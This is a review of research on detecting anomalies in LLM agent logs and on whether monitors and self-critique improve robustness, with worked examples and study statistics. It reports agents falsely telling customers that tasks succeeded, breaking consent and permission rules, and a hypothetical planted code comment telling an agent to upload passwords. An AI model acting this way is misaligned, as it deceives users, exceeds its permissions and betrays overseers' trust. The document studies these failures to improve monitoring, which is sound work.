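# Detecting anomalies in LLM agent logs, and whether alignment checks and self-critique make agents more robust

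## What an agent's log records and what the checks do

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The tools might search a code base, run a test suite, query an airline's booking system or send an email. The model only produces text, so a program around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into tool calls and passes the results back. The scaffold also supplies the tools, prompts and limits, and keeps a log. Anomaly detection for agents means searching these logs for signs of trouble, such as wasted effort, broken rules or an early mistake that will later make the task fail. Developers hope to act on those signs by checking an action against the agent's stated reasoning, interrupting the run or having the agent criticise its own work. Whether this makes agents more robust depends a good deal on what "robust"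 means.

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agent scaffolds and found that they offer the model from zero to 37 tools. Seven of the 13 use the same simple main loop, in which the model writes a thought, picks a tool and gets a result, then repeats these steps until it signals completion or the budget runs out.

### One run, written out

Suppose a user reports that a website drops the last page of search results whenever there are 41 results, at 20 to a page. An agent gets this report and the site's code. Its log might run as follows (an invented example):

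| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One function must compute the page count. Find it. | Search: look for `page_count` | Two matches: `pager.py` and its test file |
| 2 | Read the function first. | Explore: open `pager.py` | It divides results by page size and rounds down |
| 3 | 41 results would then give 2 pages. Confirm. | Reproduce: call `page_count(41, 20)` | 2 (should be 3) |
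| 4 | Adding one page should fix this. | Generate fix: append `+ 1` | File saves |
| 5 | Check that nothing else broke. | Run tests | 11 pass, 1 fails: 40 results now give 3 pages |
| 6 | Adding one is wrong when the division is exact. Round up instead. | Generate fix: replace the formula | File saves |
| 7 | Test again. | Run tests | All 12 pass |
| 8 | The fix works. | Explain: summarise the change and submit it | Run ends |

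Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write such a log, or trajectory, as

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

where tᵢ is the thought at step i (the reasoning the model puts into words), aᵢ is the action (a call to some outside operation, such as an edit or a test run), and rᵢ is what came back. Here n = 8. The action types in the table come from their list of eight, which also includes "locate" and "refactor". Sorting raw commands into a few types makes runs from different agents comparable, and it lets researchers count action n-grams, meaning n consecutive action types such as search, explore, reproduce, generate fix.

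An agent's log is less complete than it looks. Some scaffolds discard parts of it. Rombaut found that Aider, a command-line coding assistant, overwrites old messages with summaries, while OpenHands, another coding agent, keeps every event even when it condenses what the model sees. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that the model's written reasoning can also misdescribe the process that produced its answer, even when the answer is correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) observes that an ordinary log lists which tools the agent called and with what inputs, but does not mark whether the agent's statements to a user matched the data it had read, or whether its actions obeyed the rules. Someone has to check this afterwards by comparing the log with the policy.

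### Failure, anomaly and harm

A run fails when its outcome is wrong, whatever the log looks like. If the agent above had submitted straight after step 4, the run would have failed, because a search with exactly 40 results would now show an empty third page. Coding benchmarks usually check the outcome by running tests on the final patch.

An anomalous run can still succeed. Suppose an agent skips reading the code and reproducing the bug, and edits the same line repeatedly until the tests pass. The patch is fine, and a benchmark scores it the same as one from a careful run. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, by comparing each run with other successful runs on the same task. It classed 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes" because they had blind retries, missing verification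 or work in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models and depends on the cutoff score. Of the 122 runs, 15 were valid solutions that took an unusual path.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a successful run as anomalous if a shorter run reaches the same outcome. Read literally, this definition makes the eight-step example anomalous, since an agent that rounded up at step 4 would have finished in six steps. But most programmers would call steps 4 to 7 ordinary debugging.

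A run can also look normal and fail. Suppose the benchmark has a test the agent never saw, which requires a search with no results to show one empty page. Rounding up gives zero pages, so the patch would fail even though the log would match the table step for step. Sahoo and colleagues found that 54.9% of failing runs stayed fairly close to known good solutions. In a more troublesome version, the agent falsely reports success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a refund has gone through when the database has no trace of it. In simulated customer service, such "false success" made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently.

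A run can complete the task and still be unsafe. For example, the agent might reproduce the bug at step 3 by querying the live customer database, which its instructions put off limits. The patch could still be correct and pass every test. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulated 47 cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, for instance by ordering a walker, and must get consent before sharing records. Fixed code checked each action for permission and evidence as the agent took it. Across 14 models, 921 runs reached every required outcome, and 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule. The most common fault was a missing permission, which occurred in 164 runs. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but passed all the checks in 52.5%.

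Cao and colleagues report a much wider range, 27% to 78% of successes, on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Their figure is less certain because GPT-5 judged the questions that needed interpretation, and they also disqualified runs for faults such as leaving a customer's question unanswered. Breaking a rule is not always dangerous. Of the 723 violations that *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counts in customer-service runs, 449 were cases of the agent sending the user text and calling a tool in the same message. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore score how often an agent breaks constraints separately from how severe the violations are. They leave both scores out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe.

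### Where a check sits, and what it is for

Checks are easiest to run on finished logs, because these contain the whole run, often with its outcome, and a false alarm wastes only a reviewer's time. Sahoo and colleagues' method checks finished logs, but it needs at least five successful runs of the same task for comparison, so it can't be used when an agent does a task for the first time.

A monitor checks a run in progress, using only the steps so far, and can trigger a response such as a warning message or a rollback. In the example, a monitor that checked after step 4 would have to judge the "+ 1" edit before any test had exposed it, and a false alarm would disrupt the run. A monitor can also act too late. In the experiment in *Agent System Operations* (2026), the failures that remained after monitoring and repair were ones where the agent did something irreversible before the next checkpoint.

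An agent can also check itself through self-critique, in which the model rereads its own work and revises it. This needs no separate detector, but the same model that thought "+ 1" was right has to judge whether it is. In steps 5 and 6 of the example, the agent learned of its mistake from a failing test rather than from self-critique. Without the test, it might well have approved the mistake.

Wherever it is placed, a check may have up to three jobs: detect that something is wrong, locate the step where it went wrong, and help repair it. If the agent had submitted after step 4, detection would mean flagging the run, location would mean pointing to step 4, and repair would mean correcting the rounding. Locating an error is hard because its effects can appear late. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes long runs in which a bad decision at step 7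 becomes visible only at step 50, after many further decisions have built on it.

Success at detecting a faulty run does not carry over to locating the error, or from locating it to repairing the run. Liu and colleagues trained a small model that scored 81.8% at telling anomalous runs from normal ones, but it identified the exact faulty step and gave a recognisable account of the error only 53.8% of the time. The best of the untrained models they tested reached 70.4% at detection, but all of them scored below 10% at locating the error. *Agent System Operations* reports that its locating component found the exact causal step in all 72 faulty runs. Adding that component led to only two more repaired runs, a difference well within chance (p = 0.50), and slightly shorter recoveries.

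Trying to repair an agent's run can make failure more likely. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a critic that predicted failure very accurately, then let it interrupt agents mid-run. Under the least damaging setting, one agent's success rate on multi-step questions fell from 64% to 38.5%, because the interruptions disrupted more good runs than they recovered bad ones.

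### Three meanings of "robust"

In the simplest sense, an agent is robust if it rarely fails through its own mistakes. The "+ 1" edit is such a mistake, and most of the checks described so far are aimed at mistakes like it.

Engineers often use "robust" differently, to mean that results hold steady when tools fail or inputs change. For example, the test runner might time out, a database might return its columns in a new order, or a user might reword a request. Rabanser and colleagues measure this as the success rate under the disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when tools fail scores 0.75. An agent that solves 10% of tasks either way scores 1, so the ratio is only informative alongside the success rate.

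Security researchers use "robust" to mean resistant to malicious instructions in what the agent reads. If `pager.py` had contained a comment telling the agent to upload the site's passwords, a robust agent would have ignored it. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of their measures. Evidence of one kind of robustness is only weak evidence of the others. For example, there is no particular reason to expect a monitor that catches repeated edits to notice a single, cleanly executed theft.

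### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector reads 100 finished runs, of which 20 are truly anomalous.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal runs | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm: 16 of 20, or 80%. A detector can buy either at the expense of the other by becoming more or less trigger-happy, so papers often report F1, which combines them:

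F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

Some papers, including Liu and colleagues', instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for spotting anomalous runs and the F1 for spotting normal ones. The same detector scores 0.92 on normal runs, so its macro-F1 is about 0.83, considerably higher than its F1 on anomalous runs. Precision also drops as anomalies become rarer.

Many detectors give each run a suspicion score, and someone then chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate anomalous runs from normal ones, without requiring a threshold. The 20 anomalous and 80 normal runs here form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one anomalous and one normal run. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the anomalous run has the higher score, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing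 and 1 when every anomalous run scores higher than every normal run.

Advani found that no language model judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from true ones in customer-service runs, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to take confident closing language as evidence of completion. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training set. These two scores are comparable because they measure the same task on the same benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues' score of 0.766 is for separating passing from failing code runs, so it can't be meaningfully ranked against Advani's figures.

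### What each kind of study can establish

Observational studies collect agent logs and look for patterns associated with failure. Bouzenia and Pradel did this by hand for 120 runs from three agents. These studies show what happens in real runs, but they cannot easily establish causes. For example, a hard task may cause both repetitive actions and a failed patch, in which case preventing the repetition would not fix the patch. Rombaut adds that studies of this type have compared agents built on different models, so it is impossible to tell whether differences between agents come from the scaffold or the model.

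Benchmark experiments test a detector on runs with known labels, so they can measure its accuracy clearly, but only for the kinds of error in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues made their anomalous runs by inserting errors into good ones. This method produces exact labels for many runs, but it leaves uncertain how closely the inserted errors resemble natural ones.

A controlled trial runs the same tasks with and without the intervention, as Vasudev and colleagues did. This is the design that can show whether a check improves outcomes. The runs still need to be repeated because, as Huo and colleagues stress, agents are non-deterministic. A task that fails without the monitor and succeeds with it might also have succeeded on a second run without it.

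Deployment data come from real users and real faults, including ones no benchmark author thought of. Pan and colleagues note that incident reports rarely include the number of tasks or tool calls that ran without incident, and without that number, researchers can't compare failure rates before and after adding a check. Deployment data also become outdated, because a new model, tool or prompt makes the agent a different system from the one that produced them.

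## Action patterns that go with failure

An easy way to look for trouble in a log is to examine only the order of the agent's actions, ignoring what it wrote. If certain sequences are much more common in failed runs than in successful ones, a simple program can scan for them. Bouzenia and Pradel tried this on coding agents in 2025. Later studies of far more runs confirm some of the patterns and cast doubt on others.

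The original study covers 120 runs, 40 from each of three agents, with 2,822 steps in total. RepairAgent fixes Java bugs and has to stop after 40 steps, while OpenHands may take up to 100. AutoCodeRover follows a routine of searching, locating the fault and writing a patch, which takes about six steps on average, and it doesn't run tests. About 10 runs per agent succeeded and 30 failed, which matches the agents' average success rate of roughly 27%.

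### Counting action sequences

Bouzenia and Pradel sorted the actions into their eight types, mapping known tools automatically and judging the rest by hand. They dropped the 8.3% of actions that fitted no type. This turned each run into a sequence of labels, and a program recorded every group of four consecutive labels (a 4-gram).

Write S for search, E for explore, R for reproduce, G for generate fix, T for run tests and X for explain. The eight-step bug fix described earlier is then S E R G T G T X. Compare it with an invented agent that searches, explores, edits the code five times without testing, and submits:

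| Run | Sequence | 4-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | S E R G T G T X | SERG, ERGT, RGTG, GTGT, TGTX |
| Looping | S E G G G G G X | SEGG, EGGG, GGGG, GGGG, GGGX |

A run of n steps has n − 3 windows, so each of these eight-step runs has five. GGGG makes up two of the five windows in the looping run (40%) and none in the careful one. Bouzenia and Pradel added up such counts separately for an agent's successful and failed runs, then looked for 4-grams that made up a much larger share of the windows in the failed runs. They also tried windows of five and six actions, but four gave the richest set of recurring patterns.

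In RepairAgent's successful runs, the common 4-grams alternate between generating a fix and explaining or exploring, and no single pattern dominates. Its failed runs contain many windows in which the agent only generates fixes. OpenHands's successful runs mix gathering context, editing and testing. Its failed runs contain more long stretches of exploring and searching, or of fixing and testing with nothing in between. Alternating between fixing and testing is a rather weak sign of trouble, because the careful run above also contains this pattern (GTGT) as part of ordinary debugging.

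These findings rest on small counts. Eight action types allow 8⁴ = 4,096 different 4-grams, but the whole dataset has only about 2,460 windows (2,822 steps minus three for each run), or closer to 2,200 without unclassified actions. A large share of the possible patterns therefore can't occur. The problem is worst for AutoCodeRover, whose roughly 10 successful runs of six steps yield only about 30 windows. The windows also aren't independent. A RepairAgent run with 40 fix attempts in a row would contribute 37 copies of GGGG, so one or two stuck runs could put a pattern at the top of the failure list. Counting the runs that contain a pattern, rather than its total occurrences, avoids this.

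The same 4-gram can also mean different things in different agents' logs. RepairAgent's scaffold requires a test after every fix, so GGGG in its log presumably records four fixes that failed their tests. In OpenHands's log, GGGG means four edits the agent never tested. Because the labels record only the type of action, four searches for four different functions look identical to one search repeated four times.

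### Anti-patterns as rules

From the counts and their own reading of the logs, Bouzenia and Pradel named three anti-patterns:

- The agent repeats an identical action and does nothing with the result. Repeated searches of this kind occur in all three agents.
- The agent generates one fix after another without testing in between. This occurs mainly in OpenHands and AutoCodeRover.
- The agent finishes without properly validating its patch. AutoCodeRover does this by design. OpenHands sometimes writes a test to reproduce the bug but never checks that the test actually exposes it.

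They argue that agents should include checks for these patterns. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether such checks would pick out failures. They wrote similar patterns as exact rules and applied them to 2,500 runs, covering all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under five combinations of scaffold and model.

| Rule | Resolved runs that match | Failed runs that match |
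|---|---|---|
| At least 10 searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Same file read three times within 10 actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Same search query repeated within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| At least five edits with no structured plan beforehand | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| No validation command near the end, after the last edit | 63.2% | 58.2% |

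The rule that flags long stretches of searching, which Shu and colleagues call search loops, separates failed runs from resolved ones best, but it would make a poor detector. It flags about 384 of the 685 failed runs and about 746 of the 1,815 resolved runs, so its recall is 56% and its precision is 34%. Flagging runs at random would give a precision of 27%.

Task difficulty explains part of this small advantage. Search loops occur in 34.2% of runs on tasks that a person could finish within 15 minutes, and in 67.6% of runs on tasks that would take over an hour. Agents also fail the long tasks much more often. If loops had no connection with failure among tasks of similar difficulty, they would still occur in about 50% of failed runs and 43% of successful ones, because more of the failed runs are on hard tasks. Difficulty therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the 15-point gap, and perhaps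 more, since three difficulty levels are a coarse measure.

In the table, runs that end without a validation command succeed slightly more often than others, which doesn't support the third anti-pattern. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, these runs fail slightly more often. The rule is cruder than the original idea because it doesn't account for whether a test exposes the bug. Search loops are more common in failed runs on both benchmarks, and Shu and colleagues treat them as the only pattern that transfers stably. They present their rules as a way to choose which runs to inspect and don't claim to predict failure.

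Repetition also goes with failure in tasks other than bug fixing. *Reveree* (2026) covers agents doing reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does.

 

Its measure is Cliff's δ, the chance that a randomly chosen solved run has more of some behaviour than a randomly chosen failed run, minus the chance that it has less. For repeated commands, δ is between −0.36 and −0.48, so failed runs clearly repeat commands more. For moving from analysis to writing a program that solves the puzzle, δ is between +0.22 and +0.38, so solved runs do this more. Harder puzzles may also explain some of these differences.

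A smaller study gives a weaker result. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) sorts the actions of a single system into four types (explore, execute, plan and verify) and counts 2-grams and 3-grams over 347 runs. Only one 3-gram, plan, explore, plan, goes with a significantly lower success rate. Runs that contain it succeed 83.3% of the time, against 92.5% overall. Four types allow 64 3-grams, so one such result could easily be chance. Even if the link is real, five out of six runs flagged for this pattern would be successful ones.

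### Thoughts, actions and results

Bouzenia and Pradel also labelled how the parts of a run relate to each other. For each step, they checked whether the action fitted the thought before it. For each pair of neighbouring steps, they looked at how one thought led to the next, how one action led to the next, and whether the first step's result affected the next thought and action. They labelled about 14,000 pairs by hand, developing the categories from the logs rather than starting with a fixed list.

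In the table below, each cell gives the percentage in successful runs, then in failed runs.

| Relation | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action doesn't fit the thought | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 4.8 |
| Action repeats the previous one | 5.3 / 11.3 | 0.5 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 7.3 |
| Result has no influence on the next action | 0.9 / 6.5 | 2.7 / 5.3 | 21.7 / 27.2 |
| Result has no influence on the next thought | 1.7 / 3.6 | 2.8 / 7.4 | 8.1 / 5.7 |
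| Next thought misreads the result | 4.0 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 3.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Repeated actions are more common in the failed runs of all three agents, as are results that don't affect the next action. Misread results show no consistent pattern, and are slightly more common in RepairAgent's successful runs than in its failed ones.

The finding in the top row has attracted the most attention. Bouzenia and Pradel conclude that misalignment between thought and action is rare but strongly tied to failure, and that a single instance can cause a run to fail or make it much more expensive. Their best example is RepairAgent's attempt at the bug Compress_13. At step 5 the agent had a plausible fix and meant to refine it, but it submitted an empty fix instead. It then concluded that its earlier fixes hadn't worked. The run continued to step 38, although the correct patch was available by step 6.

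This case shows that a mismatch can be harmful, but the statistical evidence is much weaker than the conclusion suggests. For RepairAgent, 1 of 10 successful runs contained a misalignment, compared with 12 of 30 failed runs. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.12. A difference at least this large would therefore arise about one time in eight if misalignment were unrelated to the outcome.

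Run length complicates the comparison further. RepairAgent's failed runs average 40 steps and its successful ones 22, so a failed run has nearly twice as many chances to contain a misaligned step. Suppose every step had the same 1.4% chance of misalignment, whatever the outcome. The share of runs with at least one would then be:

- failed runs: 1 − 0.986⁴⁰ ≈ 43%
- successful runs: 1 − 0.986²² ≈ 27%

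The observed shares are 40% for failed runs and 10% for successful runs. Length alone would produce almost exactly the 40%. The 10% represents one successful run, while the calculation predicts two or three.

Rates per step avoid the length problem, but they rest on very few events. OpenHands's successful runs contain fewer than 300 steps, so its 1.0% amounts to three misaligned steps at most. AutoCodeRover's successful runs contain about 60 steps. If they had the same 4.8% rate as its failures, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no misaligned steps. The rate is higher in failed runs for all three agents, so there may well be a real association. But the data can't show how large it is, or whether misalignment causes failure, since an agent that has already gone wrong might be more likely to write one thing and do another.

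Bouzenia and Pradel recommend that agents check whether their actions match their thoughts, for instance through self-critique, and expect this to improve robustness. They didn't test this, which would require comparing runs with and without such a check. In their Compress_13 example, a scaffold that rejected empty patches with a clear error message might also have rescued the run, without any check on the agent's reasoning.

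### Are longer runs worse?

Run length is the simplest pattern, and at first the evidence on it looked clear. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared successful and failed runs of OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer in every comparison, by 12.6% to 82.5%. They suggested that stopping long runs early could save computation on attempts that would fail anyway.

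A single step-count cutoff would not work across these agents. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent's successful runs average 152 steps, while OpenHands's failed runs average 99. Majgaonkar and colleagues count each thought, action and result as a separate step, so their figures are higher than those in other studies. OpenHands's successful runs also took up to 295 steps, almost as many as its longest failed run.

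Failed runs are also long because an agent that works until it finds a fix or exhausts its budget stops early only if it succeeds. RepairAgent's failed runs average 40 steps because 40 is its limit. Rombaut adds that a link between short runs and success doesn't show whether a scaffold searches efficiently or has a low step budget.

The more serious problem is task difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Because almost every agent attempted every task, they could also compare different agents on the same task, and this reversed the result. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs were about 11% longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs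 were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

Both results can hold at once. For example, suppose a strong and a weak agent each attempt 10 easy and 10 hard tasks. Every run by the same agent on the same kind of task takes the same number of steps.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average successful run | Average failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps, solves 9 of 10 | 60 steps, solves 5 of 10 | 40.7 steps | 55.0 steps |
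| Weak agent | 25 steps, solves 7 of 10 | 50 steps, solves 1 of 10 | 28.1 steps | 43.8 steps |
| Average successful run | 27.8 steps | 58.3 steps | | |
| Average failed run | 26.3 steps | 53.6 steps | | |

In this example, each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, because most of its failures are on hard tasks, which take more steps. But when tasks of the same difficulty are compared across agents, successful runs are longer, because more of the successful runs come from the strong agent, which takes more steps on every task. Length itself has no effect on success, and it doesn't help predict the outcome once the agent and the difficulty are known.

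Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, so the reversal doesn't show that longer runs are better. A better test would be to run one agent on the same task many times and check whether its longer attempts fail more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção couldn't do this because they had only one run of each agent on each task. They advise against using length alone to detect failure, which seems right.

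### Reading before editing

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that how agents divide up their steps is a more consistent guide to whether they succeed than the total number of steps. For example, two agents took 37 and 36 actions on the same one-line bug in Django, a web framework. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet explored the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, ran several checks, and solved the task. The agent using GPT-4 edited the code repeatedly, with 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests, and failed.

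Across the 19 agents, three habits went with a higher resolve rate. The figures are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

- making the first edit later (+0.68)
- spending fewer of the first 10 steps on edits (−0.78 for spending more)
- spending more of the run on validation (+0.50)

Each of these correlations has only 19 data points, one per agent, and the agents differ in far more than their habits. Claude 3 Opus starts editing at its first step and solves 15.1% of the tasks. An agent built on the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 waits until about step nine, and agents with that model solve 78% to 79%. Newer models may be better at fixing bugs and also more inclined to read before editing, and the reading may account for little of the improvement.

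Other results from the same study make this explanation more plausible. Changing the model inside SWE-agent moved the resolve rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Changing the scaffold moved it by 3.8 points for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The validation finding also has an exception in Trae, an agent running the Doubao model, which solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation.

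Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each agent opens in much the same way whatever the complexity of the task. They suggest that a monitor could watch the first 10 steps and flag runs that start editing too soon, but because agents open this consistently, it would flag practically every Claude 3 Opus run and almost no Claude Opus 4.5 runs. It would identify which agent is weak, which its owner probably knows already. To be useful during a run, a pattern has to distinguish an agent's bad runs from its good ones.

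One way to find out whether a habit matters is to change it. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, did this for writing tests, which is one form of validation. The habit varies enormously between models. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Chen and colleagues then told two models to write tests and two others not to:

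| Model | Instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as instructed | Change in tasks solved (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | −5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | −13 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | −9 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks either way, gaining 27 and losing 27. The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from writing tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4 points worse without them to 1.2 points better. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment measured only the effect of writing new ones. But if writing tests explained much of the gap between strong and weak agents, the changes should have been larger. The clearest effect was that Kimi K2 Thinking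 used 49% fewer input tokens (the units of text a model reads) when told not to write tests.

### Failures with an ordinary sequence

Some failures barely show in the sequence of actions, because the agent takes the right kinds of action but gets their content wrong. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though each required changing at most 10 lines in one file. The best agent on each task found the correct file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In 10 of the 12 tasks, agents failed because they misjudged where in the program's design the fix belonged.

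One of these tasks involves matplotlib, a plotting library that doubles a figure's resolution setting on high-resolution screens. A bug saved the doubled value with the figure, so the setting doubled again each time someone saved and reloaded the figure. The correct fix is three lines in the code that saves figures. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but it edited four display files to try to prevent the doubling. A list of its action types would show exploring followed by editing, much as in a successful run.

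More generally, agents often fail after a good start. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that between 59% and 81% of failed runs, depending on the agent and benchmark, changed every file that the developers' fix changed. Patterns such as loops may also appear only after the decisive error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in failed runs on command-line tasks, this error occurred at a median of step 7 and the first visible evidence of it appeared at around step 16.

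### Does each agent need its own "normal"?

A detector that looks for unusual behaviour needs a baseline, and agents that perform equally well can behave very differently. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) examined 143,209 runs from 125 configurations (combinations of model, scaffold and settings). They compared all 60 pairs of configurations that shared a scaffold and had resolve rates within one percentage point of each other. The comparison used six measures, including the number of actions, the share of those actions spent exploring and the number of test runs.

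All 60 pairs differed on at least two of the six measures, and 58 differed on at least three. To see how much of this could be due to chance, Badertdinov and Golubev split repeated runs of a single configuration into two halves and compared them the same way. The halves differed on three or more measures only 0.8% of the time.

The differences can be very large even between reliable agents. On one task that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved in all five attempts, Opus averaged 67.2 actions, 25.4 of them exploring or reading, while Sol averaged 11.6 actions, 4.6 of them exploring or reading. A rule triggered by 10 searches or reads in a row could easily flag Opus's successful attempts but would almost never flag Sol's.

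An agent's behaviour is distinctive enough to identify its configuration. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each of 111 configurations with eight features, such as how often it switches between types of action and how often it finishes without a passing test. They left out outcomes, the number of actions and tool names. From a configuration's runs on half of the code repositories, they could identify it in the other half 85.1% of the time, against 0.9% by chance. Some of this accuracy may be due to configurations attempting different tasks. But when 16 configurations attempted the same tasks in five programming languages, matching them across languages was still correct 90.3% of the time, against 6.25% by chance.

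The baseline depends on the scaffold and the reasoning effort as well as the model. When Claude Opus 4.7 was moved from a generic scaffold to Claude Code, the share of edits it made with the scaffold's own editing tool rose from 37.0% to 92.4%. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from its lowest to its highest setting increased its average number of actions from 31.3 to 54.4, mostly because it explored and read more. Shu and colleagues found similar effects in their anti-pattern rules. With the same model and similar resolve rates on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Code broke the planning rule in 49.6% of runs and OpenCode in 0.4%. Repeated reading of the same file was more common in OpenCode (43.6% against 16.9%).

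So for measures like run length, the amount of exploring or the number of tests, "normal" probably has to be defined separately for each model, scaffold and effort setting. Narrower rules may transfer better. For example, Badertdinov and Golubev's measure of repeated failure counts a command only if it fails and the agent immediately retries the identical command. Such a retry is hard to defend as a working style in any agent, although it can be harmless, for instance when a server is briefly unavailable.

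Separate baselines treat an agent's bad habits as normal. Claude 3 Opus edits before reading on every task, so a detector trained on its typical runs would not flag this. Comparing a run with successful runs of the same task, as Sahoo and colleagues do, avoids this problem when such runs exist.

Automatic labelling adds errors to any of these baselines. Badertdinov and Golubev's program for classifying actions agreed with a panel of six language models on 82.4% of the main action types. If errors were independent, all four labels in a 4-gram would be right only 0.824⁴ ≈ 46% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because their test sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands.

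Baselines also go out of date quickly. On the same tasks and scaffold, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8, so a detector tuned to the older model would flag nearly every run of the newer one as abnormally short.

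## Detectors trained on deliberately corrupted runs

Action counts flag many good runs and miss failures whose sequence of actions looks ordinary. A trained detector can also read what the agent wrote, but it needs correctly labeled examples of errors. These are hard to get from real logs because people often disagree about whether a run went wrong, let alone at which step. Many researchers therefore corrupt good runs on purpose. For example, a program can replace a correct edit at step 4 with a wrong one and record the error's position and type, so nobody has to search for it.

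Three detectors from 2026 use good and bad runs differently. TrajAD learns from corrupted runs. Trajectory Guard learns only from good runs, but its developer used corrupted runs to set its alarm threshold and test the detector. Praetor, a "behavioural firewall", also learns only from good runs, and its developer tested it with simulated attacks.

### TrajAD

Liu and colleagues built TrajAD's data set, TrajBench, from a public collection of expert runs called AgentBank. The runs cover reasoning, maths, coding, web navigation and embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. A language model first discarded runs with incoherent reasoning, leaving 34,436 of 37,625. A pipeline called "perturb-and-complete" then corrupted them in three steps:

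1. It picks a step, preferably in the middle of the run, and introduces an anomaly there.
2. A language model writes the rest of the run so that it follows from the error.
3. The program labels the run as anomalous and records the changed step as the first error.

The anomalies come in three types, in roughly equal numbers. The right-hand column below shows invented versions for the page-count bug described earlier.

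| Type | How the pipeline creates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | Replace a sound thought with a flawed one, or an action with a wrong tool or input | At step 6, the agent decides that pages count from zero and subtracts one |
| Process inefficiency | Insert plausible steps that achieve nothing | The agent opens `pager.py` twice more before editing it |
| Unwarranted continuation | Make the task impossible or already finished, and have the agent carry on | A result at step 5 reports that a colleague has fixed the bug, but the agent keeps editing |

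The pipeline produced 31,742 usable corrupted runs. Liu and colleagues paired each with its original, giving 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the labeled anomaly type in 96.2% of cases and with the error's labeled position in 94.5%, which is good evidence that the labels are accurate.

TrajAD is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to read a run and output a verdict and the number of the faulty step. It reached a macro-F1 of 81.8% and located 53.8% of the errors, well ahead of the models without this fine-tuning. The original Qwen3-4B was the best of those at detection, with 70.4%.

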